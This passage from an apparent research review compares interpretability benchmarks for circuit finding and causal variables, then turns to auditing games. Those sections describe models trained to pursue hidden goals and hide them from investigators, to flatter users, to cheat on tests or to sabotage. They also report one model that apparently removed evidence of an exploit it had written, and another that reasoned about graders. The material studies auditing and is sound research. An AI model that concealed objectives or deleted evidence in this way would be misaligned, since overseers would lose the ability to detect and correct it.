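A circuit scores 0 if it recovers none of the full model's preference for the right answer, and 1 if it recovers all of it. The score can exceed 1 because some components reduce that preference, and a circuit that leaves them out will favour the right answer more strongly than the full model does.

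Earlier papers disagreed about whether this should count as success, so Mueller and colleagues defined two scores. If $k$ is the share of connections in the circuit, the integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) and the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) are

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f \, dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f| \, dk$$

Higher CPR and lower CMD scores are better. CPR is useful for finding the components that help the model get the answer, while CMD is useful for explaining everything the model does on the task, including the parts that hurt its performance.

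If $f$ never goes above 1, CMD equals 1 − CPR and the two scores always agree. They can disagree when $f$ exceeds 1. A method whose circuits had $f = 2$ at every size would have an excellent CPR of 2, but its CMD would be 1, which is worse than the CMD from choosing connections at random.

Both scores also depend mostly on large circuits. Under MIB's rule for approximating the integrals, the circuit with half of all connections accounts for 40% of the score, while the four circuits with 1% or less together account for 1.4%. A method could recover nothing at those four sizes, match the model perfectly at all the others, and still have a CMD of 0.014. The scores therefore barely measure how well a method finds circuits small enough to study, which are the ones people usually want.

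### Which methods found the best circuits?

The table gives the CMD for the three combinations of task and model on which Mueller and colleagues could run every kind of method. The last column is for a small model with a planted circuit, built in the style of InterpBench. The right connections in that model are known, so its score is an AUROC, where higher is better.

| Method | Names, GPT-2 | Names, Qwen | Multiple choice, Qwen | Planted circuit (AUROC) |
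|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Exact activation patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| Mask optimization | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Attribution methods and mask optimization clearly performed best. Information flow routes, which looks for similar vectors and makes no interventions, did far worse. Mueller and colleagues rated EAP-IG on inputs as the best method on average over both scores. Harder tasks left more room for improvement. On the hard science questions with Llama, plain EAP did best, with a circuit-model distance (CMD) of 0.18.

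Oddly, exact patching loses to its own approximations. This may be partly because it was so slow that the researchers ran it on fewer examples. It also measures connections one at a time, even though components can compensate for each other. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) give an example from the name task in *Slaying the Hydra*. GPT-2 has a group of attention heads that copy the right name to the output, and a group of backup heads that take over when the main ones fail. Patching the main group had an effect of only 0.14, compared with 0.74 for the backups. When they also held later components at their normal values, so that those components couldn't compensate, the effects were 1.16 for the main group and 0.60 for the backups.

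The planted circuit is the only case in the table where the correct circuit is known, and the methods rank quite differently on it. Information flow routes ties with EAP-IG on inputs, despite having a far worse CMD everywhere else, and exact patching does worse than random. This is weak evidence because it comes from one small model, but it is a reason to doubt that a low CMD means a method has found the right connections.

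### Finding a variable inside the model

For the second leaderboard, researchers start with a hypothesis about how the model solves the task, written as a simple program with named variables. For addition, the program might add the ones digits, store whether to carry a 1, and then add the tens digits.

Researchers test the hypothesis with an interchange intervention. For example, the prompt might be 17 + 25 and the counterfactual 30 + 47. If the program runs on 17 + 25 with the carry variable set to 0, its value for 30 + 47, it answers 32 instead of 42. The researchers then run the language model on 17 + 25 and replace the features that supposedly store the carry with their values from 30 + 47. If the model also answers 32, that supports the hypothesis. For most tasks, the score is the share of these tests in which the program and the model give the same answer.

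Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns which features to swap. It looks for a few perpendicular directions $r_i$ of length one, and swaps only the part of the activation that lies along them:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_b + \sum_i \big((h_c - h_b) \cdot r_i\big)\, r_i$$

where $h_b$ is the activation on the original prompt and $h_c$ the one on the counterfactual. Training adjusts the directions until the model's answers after the swap match the program's as often as possible.

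The other methods take their features as given. They use single neurons (here meaning the raw entries of the activation), principal components or SAE latents, and training only selects which of them to swap. The simplest baseline swaps the whole activation. These are the percentages of tests passed, averaged over layers, with the best layer in parentheses:

| Method | Position of the right answer, Gemma | Country of a city, Gemma | Carried 1, Llama | Carried 1, Gemma |
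|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77 (93) | 57 (67) | 54 (65) | 31 (35) |
| Selected neurons | 63 (84) | 53 (65) | 47 (58) | 33 (43) |
| Selected SAE latents | 51 (65) | 49 (56) | 38 (55) | 32 (44) |
| Whole activation | 44 (77) | 49 (57) | 35 (45) | 29 (35) |

SAE latents did no better than raw neurons, and often did worse. Bad descriptions partly explained the SAE results in AxBench, but they can't explain this result, because the latents were selected through training based on their effect on the model.

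DAS usually wins, but it trains its directions on the same quantity the benchmark measures. Mueller and colleagues say the result isn't surprising and treat DAS's performance as a "skyline", a level for unsupervised methods to aim at.

No method gets above chance at finding the carried 1 when Gemma does addition. The methods may have failed, Gemma may store the carry in a form that no set of directions can capture, or it may not add by carrying at all. This kind of test can't distinguish these explanations, because all three would produce the same low score.

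### Do clear differences show real progress?

Mueller and colleagues conclude from these results that interpretability has made real progress. The lay summary of *MIB* gives two reasons: newer approaches are generally more consistently effective, and the benchmark recovers known findings.

Large differences between methods show that the benchmark can distinguish them, but they are evidence of progress only if the better methods came later. In circuit localization, some did. EAP-IG, from 2024, reduced the CMD on Qwen's name task to 0.02, from 0.15 with EAP, which dates from 2023. But information flow routes, also from 2024, was not among the better methods. On the second leaderboard, SAEs brought no improvement over selecting raw neurons with learned masks, even though SAEs became popular years after researchers began using that approach.

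According to the lay summary, the circuit leaderboard tests whether a method finds the important components "regardless of what they do". A researcher could get a perfect score without knowing how the model picks the name. So the results support only the claim that people have become better and much faster at locating the parts of a model that matter for a given set of prompts.

### The 2025 competition

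In 2025, BlackboxNLP, a workshop on how language models work inside, ran a competition using MIB. This competition is the best direct evidence of what researchers do when they compete on an interpretability score. Four teams entered ten methods, eight of them for circuits (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*).

The competition attracted few outsiders. Two of its eight organisers, Dana Arad and Yonatan Belinkov, were also on the team behind one of the circuit entries. Another circuit entry and the only entry to the second leaderboard came from largely the same people.

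That group's circuit entry, by Philipp Mondorf and others, combined existing methods. Their simplest ensemble averages the scores that EAP and the two kinds of EAP-IG give each connection. Another starts a mask optimization method from EAP-IG's scores. Their "hybrid" averages all four sets of scores.

In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), Yaniv Nikankin and others kept EAP-IG's scores but changed how to build a circuit from them. They noticed that a connection can help on some prompts and hurt on others, so they resampled the training data and dropped connections whose scores didn't have a stable sign. They also reserved a fixed share of the circuit for helpful connections and replaced the usual greedy construction with integer linear programming, an exact optimization method.

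The entry with the newest idea, from Nicolò Brunello and others, scores whole paths from the input to the output instead of single connections.

The table gives CPR first and CMD second. The dash marks a score that the organisers don't report.

| Method | Names, GPT-2 | Names, Qwen | Multiple choice, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, inputs (baseline) | 1.85 / 0.03 | 1.63 / 0.02 | 1.16 / 0.08 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 2.43 / 0.03 | 1.88 / 0.02 | 1.19 / 0.04 |
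| Better selection of connections | 1.89 / 0.02 | 1.71 / 0.01 | 1.04 / 0.08 |
| Whole paths | 2.24 / 0.02 | 0.35 / 0.57 | 0.45 / – |

The hybrid has the best CPR in all three columns, but its developers tested it only on those three. Nikankin's team tested nine combinations of task and model. On CMD, they beat the best baseline in the organisers' table twice, tied twice and lost five times. Most of these differences were 0.01, but for Llama on multiple-choice questions, their CMD was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for plain EAP. Scoring whole paths worked well on GPT-2 but failed on Qwen.

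Arad and colleagues describe the gains as notable and recommend more work on ensembles and on filtering out unstable connections. They say there was no clear winner, because the best method depended on the score. They did not compare how much compute the methods need, which matters for an ensemble that runs four of them.

A method's CPR and CMD in this table can't come from the same circuits. CMD is never smaller than the distance between CPR and 1, so circuits with a CPR of 1.85 must have a CMD of at least 0.85, not 0.03. The rules allow entrants to build a separate set of circuits for each score, so no single circuit had to be good at both. Nikankin's team say that they built separate sets. They reserved places for helpful connections when aiming for a low CMD, and switched to the stability filter when aiming for a high CPR.

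The entry to the second leaderboard, by Lea Hirlimann and others, added a non-linear step to DAS during training. On Llama, this raised the average score for finding a city's country from 58 to 70, and for its continent from 75 to 84. It didn't help with the carried 1, where the score was 53 with the step and 54 without it.

These are the largest gains of the competition, but the organisers were cautious about them. They cite work showing that a flexible enough non-linear method can appear to find almost any variable, even one the model doesn't have, because the method learns to compute the variable itself. They ask for more controls, and the null tests of the previous section would be a natural choice, since a method that also finds a city's country in a network with random weights has learned it from the labels. A simpler version with much less room to compute anything scored about the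 same, which is somewhat reassuring.

### How the scores have changed since

MIB has become a standard test for new circuit methods. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tests a replacement for integrated gradients on MIB before using it for other work. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026), which finds circuits from the geometry of answer tokens, reports CPR and CMD scores comparable to those of EAP and EAP-IG.

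However, the scores are hard to compare across papers. In *Circuit Fingerprints*, most of EAP-IG's CPR scores are between 0.95 and 1.00, and CPR and CMD nearly always add up to about 1. This is expected when both scores come from the same circuits and those circuits don't overshoot the full model's performance. In the competition's results, the same method's CPR goes as high as 3.20.

By September 2026, the top entry on the official circuit leaderboard was from *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), by Aryaman Arora, Christopher Potts and others, some of whom also made AxBench. Their method, MAttr, learns its ranking by patching everything outside the circuit, which is also how MIB measures faithfulness. MAttr's average score is 5.6, which must be a CPR because a CMD of 5.6 would be terrible. On average, its circuits favor the right answer more than five times as strongly as the full model does.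 By the inequality above, their average CMD would be at least 4.6, about six times as bad as that of random circuits.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared MAttr's published circuits with those from their own method, JuntaLearner, on twelve combinations of MIB's tasks and models. MAttr had the higher CPR, mostly because of overshoot. The reported totals give average CMD scores of 0.92 for MAttr and 0.24 for JuntaLearner. Random circuits scored about 0.7 on CMD in the original benchmark, although they were made of connections, while the MAttr and JuntaLearner circuits are made of whole components.

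Vaidyanathan and colleagues also tried a summary measure that gives no credit for faithfulness above 1 and gives small circuits much more weight. MAttr still beat JuntaLearner on faithfulness by this measure, so it does find small circuits that can do the task rather than only gaming the score.

*Query Circuits* (2025), which looks for the circuit behind a single answer, changed the score differently. It caps the penalty for a circuit that behaves differently from the model, then reverses the scale so that higher is better.

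Vaidyanathan and colleagues add two measures that MIB lacks. "Kill" is how much of the task the model loses when someone patches only the circuit. "Net" is Kill minus the damage the same patch does to other tasks, because removing a component that everything depends on will ruin the name task even though the component isn't specific to it. They tested circuits of attention heads on five tasks and three models, and summarised each measure with their new weighting. Higher scores are better on every measure.

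| Method | Faithfulness | Kill | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, default settings | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Exact patching, one head at a time | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| EAP | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| MAttr | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| EAP-IG | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.29 |

MAttr nearly ties for first on faithfulness, but it trains on an objective close to that metric, and it falls behind on the other two metrics. JuntaLearner's lead on kill may also reflect its training, because it trains by patching the circuit itself and kill measures the effect of that patching. EAP-IG, the best baseline in MIB, comes last.

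Exact patching, the oldest idea in the table, is within 0.01 of JuntaLearner, the newest method, on all three measures. Exact patching does best when it ranks heads by how much they help, rather than by the size of their effect in either direction. JuntaLearner's advantage is speed on large models. On the slowest task with Llama-3.1-8B, it took 14 to 16 minutes, compared with 97 for exact patching, but JuntaLearner was slower on the two smaller models.

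### Predicting which solutions will hold up

Instead of finding circuits, entrants in the AIMO Interpretability Challenge, a 2026 competition built on the AI Mathematical Olympiad, predict whether a model will also solve altered versions of a problem. Štefánik and colleagues also criticize MIB and RAVEL as overly controlled. This is a little unfair to MIB, because its science questions come from an ordinary AI benchmark, though its largest model has only 8 billion parameters. On the competition's website, they say they want to steer the field towards robustness and practical use.

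Each test case consists of a problem, a model that solves it, and a type of change to the problem. The correct answer for the test case is "not robust" if the model fails on most of the altered versions. Mathematicians wrote each solution as a short program, so the organisers can generate as many altered versions as they need and compute the answer to each one.

Some of the changes are trivial, such as renamed variables, typos or an added irrelevant fact. Others remove a premise so that the problem has no solution, which the model should notice. In the organisers' tests, typos cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy on one problem from 60% to 30%, and rephrasing another cut GPT-5.2's from 100% to 60%. The organisers picked these cases as examples, so the results don't show how often such failures happen.

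The score is the share of correct predictions. The test set has 30 unpublished problems and at least eight models, which makes about 240 cases. The confidence-based baseline was right 69% of the time in the first trial. At that accuracy, chance alone gives a margin of error of about 6 percentage points either way. The real margin is wider because the same problem appears with several models. The organisers plan to compare the final entries case by case, which can detect smaller differences than comparing total scores.

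Entrants can raise their CPR score by overshooting, but they can't raise this one that way. However, the rules let them use token probabilities and other black-box statistics, so the winner may not need interpretability. The probe's 58% in the first trial came from the best layer and had a spread of 7.5 points across ten splits of the data, so it is hard to distinguish from guessing. The organisers scheduled the final leaderboard for December 1, 2026 and the workshop for the following week, so their proposal contains no competition results.

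## Do interpretability tools help find hidden behaviour in a model?

In the tests described so far, researchers mostly decide in advance which concept, variable or task a method should look for. But people who check a new model before its release often don't know what is wrong with it, or whether anything is. An auditing game imitates their job by having an investigator look for a behaviour that researchers have planted in a model. The altered model is called a "model organism". A tool's score is how much more often investigators succeed with it than without it.

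The current form of the game comes from a 2025 study by Samuel Marks and others at Anthropic. They trained a model to seek high ratings from reward models, the programs that grade a model's answers during training, and then trained it to conceal this objective. Three of four human teams found the objective. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) lists SAEs among the techniques that helped. But there were only four teams, and each had several techniques, so their results can't show how much SAEs contributed.

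A human team also can't replay a game once it knows the answer, so researchers replaced the humans with AI agents. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes one agent that holds hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. An agent keeps no memory between runs, so researchers can repeat the same game hundreds of times with different tools.

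### AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) contains 56 models made from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These include flattering every user, inventing citations about AI safety, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic.

Each behaviour comes in four versions, which combine two ways of planting it with two ways of teaching the model to conceal it. To plant the behaviour, some models were trained on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others were trained on 40,000 invented documents about tests in which the model had shown the behaviour. For the concealment training, an automated system tricked a model into confessing, and a language model rewrote the confessions into answers that reveal nothing. The milder training used the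 rewritten answers. The harsher training, which uses a method called KTO, also used the original confessions as examples of what to avoid.

The investigator is an agent that runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It can always chat with the target, and in most conditions it gets one extra tool. At the end it makes ten guesses, and it succeeds if a language-model judge finds the hidden behaviour among them. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times for every combination of target and tool.

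The black-box tools change how the agent gets text out of the target. With prefilling, the agent writes the first words of the target's answer and lets the target continue. With user sampling, the target writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. With text completion, the target continues raw text outside the chat format. Each tool has a "scaffolded" version, in which another language model writes many varied prompts and the agent receives all the results.

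The white-box tools are SAE latents, the logit lens, two kinds of steering vector, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

With chat alone, the agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. Scaffolded text completion raised this to 58.0%, scaffolded user sampling to 53.2% and scaffolded prefilling to 51.6%. The same three techniques without scaffolding made no difference. The effect of white-box tools depended on the target:

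| Planted with | Trained to conceal with | Average change from a white-box tool |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | The milder method | +6.7 points (40.2% to 46.9%) |
| Conversations | The milder method | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | KTO | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | KTO | −3.8 points |

The 46.9% is an average over five very different tools. One, a steering vector meant to make the target more honest, lowered success on these models by 11 points, so the other four must have averaged about 51%. Activation oracles and a vector that steers the target towards confessing performed best. SAEs and the logit lens gave little benefit on any kind of target.

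SAEs had one clear success, on a model that is sceptical of AI regulation. The agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with SAEs, because latents about regulation and criticism of governments led it to ask about AI policy. With activation oracles, it succeeded in 14 of 16. But this model was one of the 12 that Sheshadri and colleagues had used to develop their tools. All 12 had the milder concealment training, which may partly explain why the white-box tools helped only on models of that type.

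The success of the black-box tools is also partly due to how the models were trained. Scaffolded text completion found 86.6% and 82.6% of the behaviours in the two groups trained on documents about their own behaviour. Text completion involves writing documents, so some of these models may have been reproducing their training data. On the hardest group, which was trained on conversations and then with KTO, no tool of any kind beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

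### Good evidence and bad investigators

AuditBench scores a tool together with the agent that uses it. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools which looked informative in separate tests often didn't help the agent, and they call this the tool-to-agent gap.

In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it. Steering models towards honesty sometimes misled the agent, because the steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have and the agent spent its time on those. In other runs, the agent found the right clue but failed to use it. For example, one model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that passes only the given tests. The SAE showed latents for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code.

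A low score can therefore mean that the tool was poor, that it was badly set up, or that the agent was not capable enough to use it. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) shows how much the setup matters. It replaced AuditBench's honesty vector with one made from different data and applied it in a different way. On the models that had learned from documents, it reports that the agent succeeded 83 to 91% of the time, compared with 42 to 44% without steering and 35 to 39% with the original vector. The worst tool in AuditBench thus became about as good as the best one, at least on the easier targets. AuditBench's results should not be read as a ranking of what white-box and black-box methods can do in principle. Barez and colleagues call it an open challenge to adapt mechanistic tools so that agents gain a lot from them.

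### Pando

Researchers can also misjudge a tool by testing it on a model that would have given the answer anyway. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed the benchmark in *Pando* to address this problem. They trained 720 copies of Gemma 2 2B to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. In one scenario, the model decides whether to buy a car, given ten facts such as its colour and horsepower. The rule is a small decision tree that uses between one and four of those facts.

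One group of models learned to explain their decisions honestly, and another learned to answer only yes or no. A third learned to give confident but false explanations, based on facts that play no part in the real rule.

Every investigator gets the same ten inputs with the model's answers, and most also get one tool's output on those inputs. GPT-5.1 uses this material to write down a guess at the rule. GPT-4.1 then applies the guessed rule to 90 new inputs, and the score is how often its predictions match the model's answers.

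Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on what a tool can add. Let $D$ be the ten examples, $V$ the model's explanation, $W$ the tool's output, $X$ a new input and $Y$ the model's answer to it. If $\text{Acc}^*$ is the accuracy of the best possible predictor, then

$$0 \le \text{Acc}^*(D,V,W) - \text{Acc}^*(D,V) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y; W \mid D, V, X)}$$

The term $I$ measures how much the tool's output reveals about the answer to someone who already has the examples, the explanation and the new input. If the model honestly states its whole rule, $I$ is zero and even a perfect tool can't help. A benchmark built on such models would score every tool at zero if it compared the tools with a good prompt. Without that comparison, a useless tool could get credit for what the model said.

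These are the average percentages of correct predictions:

| Added to the ten examples | No explanation | Honest explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| RelP | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| SAE latents | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

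The model's own explanation helps most when it is honest. Otherwise, only the two gradient-based methods help. Both measure how strongly the model's decision responds to each fact. One of them, RelP (relevance patching), uses a modified gradient.

The gains of about 3 to 5 points may still overstate what these tools add. Zhong and colleagues also ran a simple program that finds decision trees fitting the ten examples and combines their votes. It scored 77.1, 76.3 and 78.5, about the same as plain gradients, without access to the model's internals. The program has an advantage because it searches only decision trees, and the rule is one. Even so, an investigator could have gained most of those points by reasoning better about the ten answers.

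Gradients have a clearer advantage at identifying which facts the rule uses. On models with no explanation, RelP had an F1 score of 78.4 out of 100, compared with 68.0 for the voting program and 61.6 for the agent with only the examples. Much of that advantage disappears in the predictions because the agent also has to work out the exact thresholds, and ten examples are too few for that. With rules that use four facts, every method was right only 57 to 61% of the time.

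Zhong and colleagues looked into why the other tools failed. For 80 of the car models, they took each tool's score for each fact and asked what the score depends on. Whether the rule uses the fact explained an extra 56% of the variance in RelP's scores and 2% of the variance in the logit lens's scores. The logit lens mostly responds to which fact it is looking at, so it gives "colour" a similar score in a model that decides by colour and in one that ignores it. In other words, it picks up what the model represents about the car and misses what the model does with it. The SAE scores were no better than chance at separating the facts in the rule from the others. (The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, which Google trained before anyone had planted these rules, so they may lack latents for whatever the training added.)

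It isn't easy to do much better than RelP. Zhong and colleagues had Claude Code, an AI programming agent, try 78 variations over about 25 hours, and the best beat RelP by only 1 to 2 points.

### Are planted behaviours a fair test?

Training a model on a narrow set of examples changes it in ways that ordinary training might not. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared 33 model organisms with the models they were made from. Even on unrelated text, the differences in activations contained readable hints about the planted behaviour, and an agent that used them did far better than black-box baselines. A tool that succeeds on such a model may therefore have detected marks left by the training method. The paper recommends mixing as much unrelated data as possible into the training set.

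Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the training method matters. They took two small models of about a billion parameters and planted three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods for each quirk and adjusted the training so that nearly all the models with a given quirk showed it about equally often. AuditBench doesn't control for this, so some of its models may be easier to audit just because they misbehave more often.

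The most realistic of the seven methods makes the quirk part of the model's normal training. One stage of that training teaches the model to prefer one answer from each pair. Szablewski and colleagues repeated this stage with some of the pairs changed to favour the quirk. They also made 96 "students", which learned a quirk by imitating the answers of a model that already had it.

On average, activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the trained models, 16.3% in the students and 10.8% in the models with the realistic training. The other tools' results also varied widely between training methods, and the ranking of the methods changed from one quirk to another. Shuffling the training data made little difference, so these gaps aren't just noise. Mixing in unrelated data was not a reliable remedy, since it made the activation oracles clearly worse in two of eight comparisons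 and clearly better in two others.

It is hard to rely on a tool's success rate when a different training recipe could have changed it severalfold. The tools also had help that a real auditor may lack, since the strongest results generally came from comparing the model organism with the model it was made from. But nobody knows which recipe best resembles a harmful behaviour that arises by itself, and billion-parameter models trained to like submarines are a long way from that. The low scores on the student models show that the high scores elsewhere are fragile, but they don't show how the tools would score on a real case.

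Planting a behaviour can also damage the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, examined 80 of the Pando models that had learned only to answer yes or no. These models' general chat quality was 86% of the original model's, and a judge could easily tell their step-by-step reasoning from the original's. Wang and colleagues then retrained the models on the same rules with a gentler method. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. Some of the logit lens's failure in Pando may therefore come from damage to the models, although the evidence is only a correlation.

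They then made their own model organisms from Llama 3.1 8B, with three medical biases: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis more readily in women, treating young patients more aggressively, and giving Asian patients lower doses. The models were trained only on which answer to choose, so any reasoning they write out comes from earlier training. An agent audited 163 of these models, and a judge rated the agent's description of the bias from 1 to 5.

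Black-box audits were more successful when the model's written reasoning openly used the patient's race, sex or age to reach the biased answer. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.79 between how often this happened and audit success. Race was the easiest bias to find and age the hardest, so part of the correlation may reflect differences between the three biases.

That number helps explain why black-box tools do so well in these games. They need the model to describe its behaviour, and many model organisms do. The evidence is mixed on whether white-box tools make up the difference when a model doesn't. All three white-box tools in the study helped with the race bias, which was already the easiest, but honesty steering lowered the rating on the age bias by 0.21.

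### Predicting experiments on natural behaviour

One way around the problem is to study behaviours that researchers didn't plant. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) examines odd things that ordinary models do in response to real users' prompts. Nobody knows the true cause of such a behaviour, but researchers can test a proposed cause by changing the prompt.

In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain a program with the function randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random number by the first value and adds the second. randomNum(10, 2) therefore gives numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma said 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 answers. The parameter names caused this mistake. When an AI investigator renamed them "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 answers.

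An automated system found thousands of such cases and ran the experiments. Karvonen and colleagues turned them into claims of the form "this edit would change how often the behaviour occurs". A claim counts as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the edit changed the rate by 15 points or less. The false claims are plausible, because each proposes a cause that the investigator had thought worth testing.

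A second agent then reads the conversation and the claim, and estimates the probability that the claim is true. It can also use one of three tools: activation oracles, SAE latents with descriptions, or a natural language autoencoder (NLA). An NLA consists of two language models. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. Training rewards descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions.

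These are the AUROC scores on 1,294 claims about Gemma, with three different models as the predictor:

| | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With SAE latents | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two tools made Gemini's predictions much worse. The result was the same on a second target model, with more tool calls, and after Claude Fable 5 spent a night searching for better prompts and settings. These predictors are much stronger than the agent in AuditBench, so a weak investigator is a less convincing explanation for the tools' failure to help here.

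The predictors did use the tools. When the NLA changed Opus's prediction, it was usually towards the edit having no effect. Opus's accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims and fell from 73% to 63% on true ones, which roughly cancels out. In one case, Gemma looked up the streaming channel "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. It had copied the name from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The NLA's descriptions were about famous streamers, so Opus wrongly predicted that changing the default would have no effect. Without the NLA, Opus had correctly traced the name to the default setting.

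Karvonen and colleagues think the tools do better in auditing games because a planted behaviour shows up as something out of place. For example, a model's secret word can appear in its activations when nothing in the prompt mentions it. When a behaviour arises naturally, its cause is usually already in the prompt. The NLA's descriptions nearly always covered both the cause and the behaviour, but they stated the connection between the two for only 3 of 479 true claims.

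Pando reached much the same conclusion, that most tools show what a model represents but not how the model uses it. Gradient methods were the exception in Pando, but Karvonen and colleagues didn't test any. They also excluded tools that intervene on the model, such as steering and activation patching, because those come close to running the experiment itself. Their result is therefore strong evidence against three popular tools that read activations, but little evidence about the methods that look most promising for this question.

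These tools may be better at suggesting hypotheses, as Peng and colleagues argue for SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues checked this against four published cases in which an NLA had helped explain a strange behaviour. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models without mentioning the cause. In every case, the cause was among a model's first three guesses at least 60% of the time. The people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes, which may have made the guessing easier. Someone also has to notice the behaviour first, and a tool that flags strange activations across thousands of conversations could help with that.

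### When a model's own statements can't be trusted

White-box tools should matter most when a model can't or won't report something. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, give two examples from Anthropic's audits. During Claude Opus 4.8's training, NLAs revealed cases where the model seemed to be thinking about how a grader would judge it, although neither the prompt nor the answer mentioned grading. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview removed the evidence of an exploit it had written, and the NLA described this as an attempt to avoid detection.

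In both cases the auditors could see what the model did but wanted to know why, since a model might delete the same files to tidy up or to deceive. AuditBench doesn't test whether investigators can find the reason for a behaviour, because they only have to identify the behaviour itself. All 14 behaviours appear in the model's output if someone finds the right prompt, so black-box tools have a fair chance of finding each one. Karvonen and colleagues do test explanations of why a model behaves as it does, but only for causes that can be confirmed by editing the prompt. They accept that their test is a stand-in for cases where no such experiment exists, and argue that a tool that fails the checkable cases deserves less trust on the others.

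Bazzani and Mossing tried to build tests closer to real use. In one, Qwen3-8B has to guess something about the writer of a text, such as their age group or native language. For almost all of 32 ways of asking, it was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. So the activations contained knowledge that the model didn't report when asked. But Claude Opus 4.8, given only the text, did much better than Qwen3-8B did with either. An auditor with access to a stronger model might therefore not need the NLA, but this option isn't available for auditing the strongest model.

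Another test checks whether the NLA's description reveals why Qwen got a question wrong. Qwen sees 30 multiple-choice questions with the right answer marked, then one with a wrong answer marked. If it gets the last question wrong, a judge reads the description and decides whether the mark misled Qwen or Qwen would have made the mistake anyway. The score rose early in the NLA's training and then stopped improving, and changes to the NLA's design didn't help much. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may contain little information about what Qwen would have answered without the wrong mark.

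They also found that training an NLA for longer can make it worse for auditing. Reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became less likely to reveal the method behind a maths answer or the period of an old book. An NLA can reconstruct an activation well by repeating the text that produced it, but this gives an auditor no new information.

A tool need not read activations to get past a model's silence. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, train a model on open examples of a suspected behaviour while changing only a small part of its weights. A model that already has the behaviour learns it faster. They compare the behaviour's strength after this limited training with its strength after training without the limit:

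$$R = \frac{\text{score after training a fraction } p}{\text{score after training everything}}$$

Researchers first made five pairs of models, in which one model had a behaviour that appeared only when it believed nobody was checking its answers. Ten prompting attacks failed to distinguish the paired models, but the limited training separated all five pairs. The training also worked on a natural behaviour. A large search had found prompts that make Qwen3.6-35B falsely claim to have run code, but none that make it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the trainable weights, $R$ was 0.64 for the false claims and 0.00 for the other two behaviours.

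This method can only confirm behaviours that the auditor already suspects. Kane and colleagues haven't compared it with other tools in a realistic audit. They tested it on only seven of the AuditBench models built on the smaller Qwen 3 14B, chosen after a preregistered check of how clearly each model showed its supposed behaviour.

A real audit can also conclude that nothing is wrong. AuditBench tells its agent to look for a planted behaviour, gives it ten guesses, and includes no models without one, so false alarms lower a tool's score only by wasting the agent's time. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included two harmless models in its test of Anthropic's own audit. A person working with an automated agent identified all three saboteurs and cleared both harmless models. But the saboteurs had not been trained to conceal what they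 were doing, and auditors would most need to see inside a model when it is concealing something.

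## Do benchmarks pull research toward safety-relevant understanding or away from it?

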